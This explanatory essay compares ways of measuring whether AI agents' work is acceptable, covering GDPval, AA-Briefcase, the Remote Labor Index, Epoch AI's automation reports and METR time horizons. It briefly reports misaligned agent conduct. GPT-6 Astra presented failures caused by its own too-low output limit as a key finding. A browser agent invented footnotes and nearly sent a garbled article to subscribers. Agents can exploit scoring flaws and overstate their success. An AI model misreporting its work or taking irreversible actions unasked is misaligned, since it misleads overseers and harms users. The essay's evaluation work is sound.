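OpenAI designed the test, hired the graders and sells several of the models, so some suspicion is reasonable. A competitor's model came first in the initial results, which is evidence against crude favouritism. *GDPval* also states that the experts' pay did not depend on how the models performed.

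A more serious concern is that a developer can train a model for the developer's own test. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had given an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. The training may well have made the model better at real documents too, but outsiders can't easily distinguish that from growing familiarity with the test. Independent results on private tasks would be better evidence.

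OpenAI has since stopped including the win-or-tie rate in its main launch tables. In July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reported a rating from another organisation's version of the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its table of professional tasks included neither measure.

### Ranking models against each other

The rating in the GPT-5.6 announcement comes from GDPval-AA, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The current version, described in *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, uses OpenAI's public tasks but gives every model the same scaffold, with web access and a command line. A panel of judges compares the models' deliverables in blind pairs. GDPval-AA avoids two of the problems with OpenAI's scores, because Artificial Analysis doesn't make the models it tests and gives them all the same tools. But the benchmark doesn't directly compare the models' work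 with a professional's.

The results of these comparisons determine each contestant's *Elo rating*, a score long used in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one contestant will beat the other. On the usual scale, a contestant rated A has a 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) chance of beating one rated B. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. In OpenAI's July table, Claude Fable 5 had about 1,760 and GPT-5.5 about 1,494, so the formula predicts that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 82% of the time.

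The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so their absolute level is arbitrary. Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890 and GPT-5.5 at 1,769 in an archived leaderboard from June 2026. OpenAI's July table, which used the second version of the test, listed the same models at about 1,600 and 1,494. Both ratings were nearly 300 points lower, although the models hadn't become worse, and the predicted chance of Opus 4.8 beating GPT-5.5 barely changed, from 67% to 65%.

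For the same reason, an Elo rating doesn't measure whether the work is acceptable. Judges only have to say which memo is better, so the ratings could be identical whether every model wrote memos that a partner could sign or memos that the partner would throw away.

Including human work in the ranking would help somewhat, because the gap between a model's score and the professionals' score would then predict a win rate. A wiki page, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, says the second version anchored its scale to human work. The current version fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Even with a human anchor, a win rate against an expert would not show how many deliverables are usable.

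AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, combines a ranking with a check on whether the work meets its requirements. It has 91 private tasks from four simulated projects, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The information an agent needs is scattered through nearly 2,000 files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, and some of it is contradictory. Artificial Analysis grades each task using a rubric of pass-or-fail checks on instructions, evidence and conclusions, and two comparisons with another model's deliverable, one for the quality of the analysis and one for presentation. It then combines all three results into a single Elo score.

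At launch, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on this score, but Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that the model passed every check on only 3% of tasks, and that on 31 of the 91 tasks no model scored above 50%. Passing every check is a severe standard that a careful professional might also miss on some tasks. Still, a buyer who saw only the ranking could easily have expected Fable 5 to deliver finished work.

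These results are also relevant to the objection about clear briefs. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the written instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. They most often failed by missing requirements, including ones buried in the source files. Weaker models were more likely to overlook relevant files entirely or return nothing usable.

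Rubric scores have risen since, and they don't follow the Elo ranking closely. In November 2026, Anthropic published both measures for several models:

| Model | Rubric score | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1,785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1,611 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1,569 |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 met almost the same share of rubric requirements, but Opus 5.5 was 189 Elo points ahead, so the gap must come mainly from the comparisons of analysis and presentation. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranked a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, first with a score of 1,811, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

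An investment firm benefits from better analysis and clearer slides. But if the memo leaves out a debt that the partners asked about, someone has to find and fix the omission, and the firm can't predict from the Elo score how often that will happen. The rubric score is closer to what the firm needs, but an average doesn't show how many deliverables were complete, as with JobBench. To plan its checking, the firm would need to know the share of deliverables that meet every requirement it cares about.

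## Asking whether a paying client would accept the work

Clients usually send a freelancer a brief, look at what comes back and decide whether to accept it, without writing a rubric first. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a test based on that decision. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects that human professionals, most of them freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The main measure is the *automation rate*, the share of projects for which human graders judge the AI deliverable to be at least as good as the professional's.

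The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. The agents also worked under better conditions by then, and much less is public about how the later figure was produced.

### Where the 240 projects came from

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories that Upwork uses to sort its jobs. They dropped work that needs someone on site, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They then posted a job on Upwork for each of the 43 remaining categories, offering to buy samples of past work.

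The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and collected 550 projects at an average price of $41. They removed projects unsuitable for a test, such as those that required the freelancer to talk to the client along the way or whose files opened only in proprietary software. This left 240 projects in 23 categories. Of these, 207 came from the job posts, and most of the others were digital work that the researchers found online and used with the makers' permission.

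For each project, the professional supplied the brief, the input files and their deliverable, and reported how long the work took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

Most of these are real commissions, which is the index's main advantage over tests that use tasks experts wrote or adapted. But they aren't a random sample, because the freelancers chose which samples to sell and probably picked jobs that had gone well. That would raise the standard the AI has to meet, though such jobs may also have had unusually clear briefs, which would help the AI. For the work found online, the price is what the maker said the labour was worth, and a client may never have paid it.

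### What the graders decide

A grader reads the brief, looks through the input files and compares the two deliverables in a web-based viewer. There are three possible verdicts on the AI version:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the professional's version, or is much lower in quality, so that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
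3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better overall than the professional's version.

Verdicts 2 and 3 count towards the automation rate. Three people grade each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every rubric item and still fall short of professional standards.

The scale has no obvious place for work that is slightly weaker than the professional's but still good enough. This may matter a good deal, because many of GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval fell into this group. A client who needs a logo by Friday might accept a slightly weaker one. If graders for the Remote Labor Index reject such work, the automation rate understates how much AI work clients would accept. The graders also know which version is the professional's, which could make them harsher on the AI's.

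The short grading time could also make the rate too high. Graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable, and Mazeika and colleagues asked them to take no more than 20. That is probably long enough to see that an animation looks amateurish, but it may be too short to find a wrong formula in a spreadsheet, which a paying client might discover a month later.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this doesn't establish that they would pick out the same successes, because nearly every deliverable failed in 2025. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time, since 0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94.

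The paper has better evidence. When graders compared two AI deliverables and could pick either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and they chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. The researchers also audited every AI deliverable that graders had marked as a success. They expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work becomes more complex. Graders who accepted 41% of deliverables at random would agree only about 52% of the time, so at that acceptance rate a new agreement figure would be much more informative than the old one.

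### How agents failed in 2025

Manus, a general-purpose agent from Butterfly Effect, did best of the six agents in the first round, completing six projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two, so a handful of different verdicts could have changed the ranking. The six projects Manus completed were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 in total, or about 1.2% of the value of the whole set.

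Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of fault. One deliverable could have several.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video where the brief asked for 8 minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
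| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Many of these faults would be obvious to anyone who opened the file. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check and fix their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the product or using it. An agent that played back its eight-second video should have noticed the problem. Poor quality is harder to fix this way, because the agent has to recognise that a drawing looks amateurish and be able to draw a better one.

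The few successes were mostly in work that depends on text, sound or a single image. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and produced logos and advertisements. They also did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts.

### A better setup and better models

Later models improved slowly at first. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork software, reached 4.17%, or ten projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models, all of which beat that record.

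| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | In Anthropic's November 2026 table | 17.9% | 43 | Not stated |
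| GPT-6 Astra | In Anthropic's November 2026 table | 20.8% | 50 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | In Anthropic's November 2026 table | 21.3% | 51 | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | Not stated |

The project counts follow from the percentages, which all match whole numbers out of 240.

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, so that score represents 35 successes. The final score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes in 240 projects, so Fable 5 apparently succeeded on three of the remaining 22.

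The July agents also worked under much better conditions than the first ones. The original tests had a limit of $30 per task, according to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard page kept by Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs. The first agents had tools to generate images, speech and video, and worked through either typed commands or a basic system for operating a computer screen. In July, the Center for AI Safety ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, and added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D modelling and Kdenlive for video editing. It could work for up to 24 hours, with a powerful graphics chip if the project needed one.

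The Center for AI Safety also added a *worker-critic loop*, in which a second agent reviews the deliverable as a demanding client would. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent then revises the work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The loop addresses the 2025 agents' tendency to submit work without checking it properly. Using it still counts as delegating finished work, because no person steers the agent.

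The Center for AI Safety reports that the loop improved results, but it doesn't say by how much. Opus 4.8 completed twice as many projects as Opus 4.6, but it is a newer model and also had the better setup. Running Opus 4.6 in the new setup would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setup. If Opus 4.6 scored 7% there, for example, about two-thirds of the gain would have come from the setup.

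Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are easier to compare because both ran in Claude Code with the same tools and a critic. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, mainly because it costs more per *token*, the unit of text by which developers charge. The Center for AI Safety set both budgets so that most projects would finish within them. The larger budget may still have paid for extra rounds of criticism on some projects, but most of the difference probably comes from the model.

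A client who pastes a brief into an ordinary chat window will probably get worse work from the same model, because it won't have the desktop applications, the critic or the 24 hours.

### A ring and an advertisement

Two of the projects that the Center for AI Safety published in July give a better idea of the standard than the percentages do.

In one, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut centre stone (a long oval with pointed ends) instead of the original emerald cut (a rectangle with trimmed corners). The agent receives a reference photo and a table of specifications, and must return an updated 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

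Fable 5's ring was much better than those from earlier models and could pass at a glance, but the Center for AI Safety judged it unprofessional because the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were crude and rounded. Prongs are important to a ring even though they take up little of the picture, and a jeweller would probably have to remodel them before making it. Someone with 3D modelling skills might fix them fairly quickly, but the client would still be paying for unfinished work.

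In the other project, Skyline Tree Services wants an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds in a flat, two-dimensional style. It should show the company's tree-care process and build trust in the brand. The only input file is a recording of the voiceover, so the agent has to invent all the characters and scenes, keep them consistent, and time them to the narration.

The newer models produced smoother animation that matched the audio better than earlier attempts, but the Center for AI Safety writes that a client would not accept Fable 5's version as finished work. It doesn't name a specific fault here, though it does for the ring. Parts of this brief are easy to check, such as the length of the video and whether it uses the recording. But whether the video would make a homeowner trust the company with a chainsaw depends on the overall impression it gives, and an advertisement could pass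 all the simple checks and still look too amateurish to broadcast.

A third example, a floor plan with images of a redesigned bathroom, also fell short. GPT-5.5 submitted a picture from an image generator instead of an actual image of its 3D model.

### The jump to 41.3%

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is more than double that of Fable 5.1, which came out only two months earlier. The score comes from a table that Anthropic published with the model. The table doesn't show who graded the projects, how much each agent could spend or whether there was a critic. For methods, it refers readers to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, a post on a personal blog (Vonk, 2026), describes all the table's figures as Anthropic's own measurements. Scale Labs' leaderboard, as of July 2026, can't be used to check the score independently, because its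 top entry is Fable 5.

Who grades the projects matters a lot. Scale Labs employs people to grade the official results, and an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that people did. Of the 240 projects, 230 are private, so Anthropic presumably needed the index makers' cooperation to run the test. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that the usual graders were involved.

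The other scores in the table are some reassurance. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, close to the 15.8% that human graders gave Fable 5 in July. It would probably have scored much higher if Anthropic had used a far more generous setup or far more lenient graders for the whole table. This argument fails if Fable 5.1's score comes from an earlier run under different conditions, and the table doesn't show whether it does. Anthropic also didn't use Fable 5.2's highest effort setting for this test, so that model's score doesn't seem to come from setting everything to the maximum.

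Other evidence also makes a large improvement in this kind of work plausible. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 reads charts better than its predecessor, scoring 73.4% against 44.8% on a test of visual recognition, and an agent with better vision should be better at noticing flaws such as crude prongs on a ring. Anthropic also advertises the model for 3D design and animation.

Chance alone can't explain the jump. A score of 41.3% means 99 successes in 240 projects. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the standard error would be √(0.4125 × 0.5875 / 240), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, which gives a range of roughly 35% to 47%. Fable 5.1's score is far below that range. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only one project apart, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one over the other.

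The margin of error covers only chance in which projects ended up in the test. Lenient graders, a generous budget and the way the researchers selected the projects could each shift the result by more than six points. Scale Labs gives no margin for the automation rate.

### What a client can't learn from the rate

The index leans towards design and media, including 3D modelling, architecture, graphics, video and audio, but it also covers data analysis and web applications. Mazeika and colleagues defend this mix, arguing that earlier tests concentrated on software, research and writing while real freelance work is much more varied. The index helps correct that imbalance, but its average is a poor guide for an investment firm whose analysts mostly write memos and update spreadsheets.

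The firm also can't assume that its own work improved as much as the index did. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on AutomationBench's business workflows rose from 31.4% to 51.4%. But the rubric score on AA-Briefcase, which is closer to writing memos from scattered files, rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could score 100% on the index and still do worse than humans at the kinds of work it excludes, such as tutoring and managing a team.

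If a client whose projects closely match those in the index sends ten briefs to Fable 5.2, about four of the deliverables should be acceptable. Somebody still has to inspect all ten and find another way to get the other six done. Reserving the long projects for people wouldn't help much, because the Center for AI Safety found in July that the success rate was no lower on projects that take people longer.

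Rates for each category of work would be more useful than the overall rate. Suppose Fable 5.2 succeeded on 80 of 100 audio, image and writing projects and on 19 of the other 140. Its overall rate would still be 41.3%, but a client could delegate the first group with some confidence and keep most of the second. If its success rate were about 41% in every category, the category would not help the client decide what to delegate. Anthropic's table gives only the overall rate, and the pattern of successes from 2025 would be a risky guide because the best agent completed only six projects that year.

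Mazeika and colleagues also propose *autoflation*, which measures how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if the client uses the cheapest acceptable version of each, whether human or AI. Where the AI fails, the calculation uses the freelancer's price and leaves out the cost of the failed attempt, so it assumes the client knows beforehand which projects to give to the AI.

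## Testing AI on an organisation's own tasks

A manager considering giving work to an agent can first test the agent on that work. The agent gets a job that staff already do, with the files and guidance a new employee would get, and the manager judges the result as if a colleague had submitted it. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept the work. Work for an employer usually also has to match the house style, agree with what the organisation has already published, and withstand colleagues' questions.

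Epoch AI ran three tests of AI agents on its own work in 2026, and the agents fell short of its standard in each. The tests are small and Epoch AI is an unusual employer, but its researchers described what went wrong, which is often more useful to a manager than a score.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

Anson Ho, a senior researcher, made the first attempt in February. He argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that tests like GDPval have to use clean, self-contained tasks so that testers can run them quickly and often, which makes them a poor guide to messy work. He also estimated that having experts complete every GDPval task once would cost about $700,000. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of his own tasks, which he chose because they mattered to his work and would probably be hard for AI.

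| Task | What the agent had to work from | Result | Even odds of success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | The paper, the live page, descriptions of the graphs and the parameter ranges | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about a forecasting survey | The questions, outcomes and results, with links to earlier articles | Readable, but with so many errors that Ho would rather start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
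| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website | The finished draft | Main text copied to Substack, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The last column gives Ho's forecasts of when an agent's first try would have a 50% chance of producing something he would use.

The economic model simulates the effects of AI automation and has more than forty parameters. Claude Code quickly built a working website, but many of the site's predictions were far from those of the official version, and it lacked a feature for comparing different settings. The wrong predictions are the more serious fault because a visitor probably wouldn't notice an incorrect growth rate without checking it against the original.

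Claude Opus 4.5's first draft of the article had no graphs or links and left out some of the survey questions. It also explained why forecasters had misjudged a cybersecurity benchmark, using claims that Ho could find no justification for. Ho normally gets comments from colleagues too, so he sent Claude about forty over two rounds. The next versions had graphs and links but also new faults. By that point Claude was writing a draft for a human to finish, and even that didn't save Ho any work.

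The third task usually takes Ho about two hours, and he calls most of it "boring grunt work". Claude's browser extension couldn't copy the whole document at once, and after a restart it began reading the text one screenshot at a time. Ho switched to ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, which copied the main text on its second try but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. A grader who saw only the finished page would miss that risk.

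These results suggest that managers shouldn't simply give agents the jobs that people find easy. Ho finds writing an article easier than rebuilding the model, yet he expected agents to be able to rebuild the model first.

He also didn't expect to lose his job once agents could do all three tasks, because the work would shift to whatever they still did badly. For example, Epoch AI's staff write questions before podcast interviews. If Claude became better at that, the staff would still have to understand the guest's answers and think of good follow-up questions during the recording.

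### The October and November rounds

In October, Epoch AI expanded Ho's experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the same context as a new hire would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

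This is much closer to delegation than Ho's test, because nobody restarted a failed run or commented on a draft. The models also had to gather their own context, so Brand and Burnham's objection that other tests are too self-contained applies less here.

Epoch AI based its grading standard on what it would expect from an employee. Its staff graded the work by hand, according to *Kelly Hong*, Epoch AI's author page for the researcher who led the reports. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average.

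Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every deliverable if a human had submitted it. The average alone doesn't show this, because an average like that could include several perfect deliverables.

The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that needs judgment, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

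Strong and weak work could appear in the same project. The models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, and it set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. If Epoch AI had published the result, it would have misled readers, because the limit had stopped the models before they could finish.

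Fable 5.1 failed in a different way on the graphic design task. It received many examples of Epoch AI's style but returned a graph cluttered with information. A staff designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. The examples apparently weren't enough for Fable 5.1 to work out what to omit.

On November 17, Hong published results for six models, and again none met the employee standard. The new Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short on this one employer's work even though they had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

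An agent could improve a lot and still receive this verdict, since one that went from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 90% would still fail a standard of 100%.

### Why two-thirds of a rubric can be worth very little

Suppose a partner at the investment firm asks two agents for a due-diligence memo and checks each memo against nine requirements, three of which are essential.

| Requirement | Essential? | Memo A | Memo B |
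|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt matches the accounts | Yes | Met | Not met |
| Repayment dates are correct | Yes | Met | Not met |
| Recommendation follows from the true figures | Yes | Met | Not met |
| Describes the business | No | Met | Met |
| Covers the main competitors | No | Met | Met |
| Has no spelling mistakes | No | Met | Met |
| Uses the firm's template | No | Not met | Met |
| Labels every chart | No | Not met | Met |
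| Stays under ten pages | No | Not met | Met |

Both memos meet six of the nine requirements, or 67%. An assistant could probably fix memo A within an hour, and the partners could rely on its figures in the meantime. Memo B looks more professional, but an analyst would have to go back to the accounts, correct the debt figure and rethink the recommendation, which is most of the original job. If nobody noticed the errors, the firm might buy a company it can't afford.

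Giving the essential requirements more weight only partly helps. If each essential requirement counts three times as much as each of the others, memo A scores 80% and memo B scores 40%. But an agent that wrote one memo of each kind would average 60%, and the partner couldn't tell from that average that half its memos were unusable.

An agent can also have a high average score but produce very few complete deliverables, because each requirement is another chance to fail. If it meets each of the nine requirements 65% of the time, independently, it meets all nine only 0.65⁹ of the time, or about 2%, and the three essential ones 0.65³ of the time, or about 27%. In practice, failures often occur together, since an agent that misreads the accounts will probably get several things wrong at once. The share of complete memos would therefore probably be higher than 2%, but still far below 65%.

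The same arithmetic suggests that progress could look slow and then speed up. If the agent met each requirement 85% of the time, it would complete about 23% of its memos. At 93%, it would complete about half. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, partly because the agents may have met the easier requirements first. If so, the last few requirements could take a long time, but an agent that could meet them would suddenly be able to take over whole tasks.

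### How far the results apply elsewhere

Eleven tasks is a small sample, especially with only one attempt at each. An agent with a 24% chance of completing any task of this kind would fail all 11 about one time in twenty, since 0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05. The October result is therefore good evidence that agents couldn't do most of this work unaided, but weak evidence that they couldn't do even a fifth of it.

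Epoch AI is also an unusual workplace because it is a research organisation whose staff study AI. Much of their work requires the kind of judgment that the agents lacked, so a team that mainly updates spreadsheets could probably hand over more of its work. But Epoch AI's staff know more about AI than most office workers do, so another organisation might get worse results from the same models. Ho thought that heavier users could get more out of the agents than he did. It's hard to say which of these differences matters most, and 65% isn't a reliable forecast for other teams.

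The graders were Epoch AI's own staff, who are the right people to decide whether Epoch AI would use something. But they know the house style well enough that they could probably recognise an AI deliverable, and that might make them harsher. Ho had written the original version of the article he asked Claude to write, and someone in that position can easily treat every departure from the original as a mistake.

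This bias can't explain all the failures. Whether the graph is cluttered is partly a matter of taste, but invented footnotes and wrong predictions are errors no matter who is grading.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also describe a test that depends much less on taste. Agents had to invent a technique for training AI models that worked as well as a recent human one they had never seen, and the test measured the improvement directly. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", which is a good reason not to accept an agent's own account of its success.

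Requiring work to meet every rubric item on the first attempt may also be stricter than the standard employees meet. Ho gets many comments on his articles before they appear, and most organisations revise their staff's work. An agent that misses two items out of twenty fails under Epoch AI's rule, but a good employee's first version might miss two as well. To find out, an organisation has to test its employees' work the same way.

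### A test that another organisation could run

Ho suggests a simple procedure for people in other fields. They should pick three tasks that they do regularly, preferably ones that take up much of their time, and let an agent try them. Then they should write down how far it got and what stopped it, and forecast when that obstacle will disappear. This takes an afternoon and will reveal the most obvious problems. A firm that is about to reorganise a team around AI needs stronger evidence, and could get it like this:

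1. Draw the tasks at random from the team's recent work before anyone has tried them on an agent. Use unpublished work where possible. Ho had to tell Claude not to read other articles in the newsletter, because the finished version was among them, and a locked folder would be safer than an instruction.

2. Write down everything the agent will receive. The context that a new hire would get is a sensible rule, including style guides and examples of past work. The agent's account should let it prepare an article, a payment or an email, but not send it.

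3. Ask the person who normally accepts the work to list the requirements and mark the essential ones before seeing any results. Then check the list against a few old deliverables that the organisation was happy to use. If one of them fails an "essential" requirement, the requirement probably isn't essential.

4. Give the same briefs to employees who haven't done those particular tasks before. They should also get one attempt and no comments from colleagues.

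5. Have someone who isn't grading remove names, file properties and other clues from all the deliverables. Nobody should grade a task that they did themselves, either in the test or originally. Afterwards, ask the graders to guess which deliverables came from AI. If they are nearly always right, the test wasn't really blind, and anyone reading the results should know that.

6. Keep a log of every time a person steps in, with the number of minutes it took.

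7. Run the agent several times on each task, and repeat the whole test with the same requirements when a better model comes out. Tasks that agents have already mastered, like the basic chart task that Epoch AI dropped, should stay in the total so that the successes count too.

The employees' results in step 4 make the agent's results easier to interpret. Suppose the investment firm tests 12 tasks, and the partners accept 5 of the agent's deliverables. If they accept 9 from employees, the agent did worse than staff, although with so few tasks the gap could be luck. If they accept only 5 from employees, the agent did about as well as staff, and the low acceptance rate may be due to unclear briefs or to the partners writing down a stricter standard than they normally use.

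The log in step 6 matters because a little help can turn a failure into an apparent success. The firm should decide beforehand how it will count each kind of help:

| What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The tester forgot to share a folder and fixed the mistake | As delegated work, because the error was the tester's |
| The agent asked which currency to use and someone answered | Separately, with the time the answer took |
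| The agent got stuck and someone restarted it | As a failed attempt, followed by a new one |
| Someone pointed out a wrong total | As a draft; the grader scores the version from before the comment |

Under these rules, the grader would have scored Claude's first version of Ho's article, which had no graphs, rather than the version that came after forty comments.

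## Measuring long tasks and multi-stage projects

In the investment firm's sample, the agent did nine of ten spreadsheet updates acceptably but only one of ten due-diligence memos. An update takes an analyst two hours and a memo takes 40 hours, so the firm might conclude that AI fails more often as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based a widely shared measure of AI progress on this idea.

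A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human hours to a curve

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight hours counts as a four-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. Like new hires, the professionals know little about a task beforehand, so someone already familiar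 with the project would often be faster.

The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes in case it exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, *p(t)* is the predicted chance of success, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply that chance falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p(t)* is 50%. Setting *p(t)* to 80% and rearranging gives log₂ t = log₂ h − (ln 4)/β.

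For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The longer time is 5.5 times the shorter one, or about 2.45 doublings, so β is (ln 4)/2.45, or about 0.565. Putting that back into the formula gives a prediction for any length of task:

| Human time | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
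| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. But for a firm that can tolerate only one bad result in a hundred, the safe limit is probably far below the 50% horizon.

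A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A working week, give or take

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, since the test had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those tasks take people. Choices in the analysis had also begun to affect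 the estimates more. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR needed longer tasks, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results from an expanded set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year. The one-week figure is rough because most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

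Errors in the human times can shift a horizon a lot. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Including people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are much better evidence of the speed of progress than of the length of task a model can handle today.

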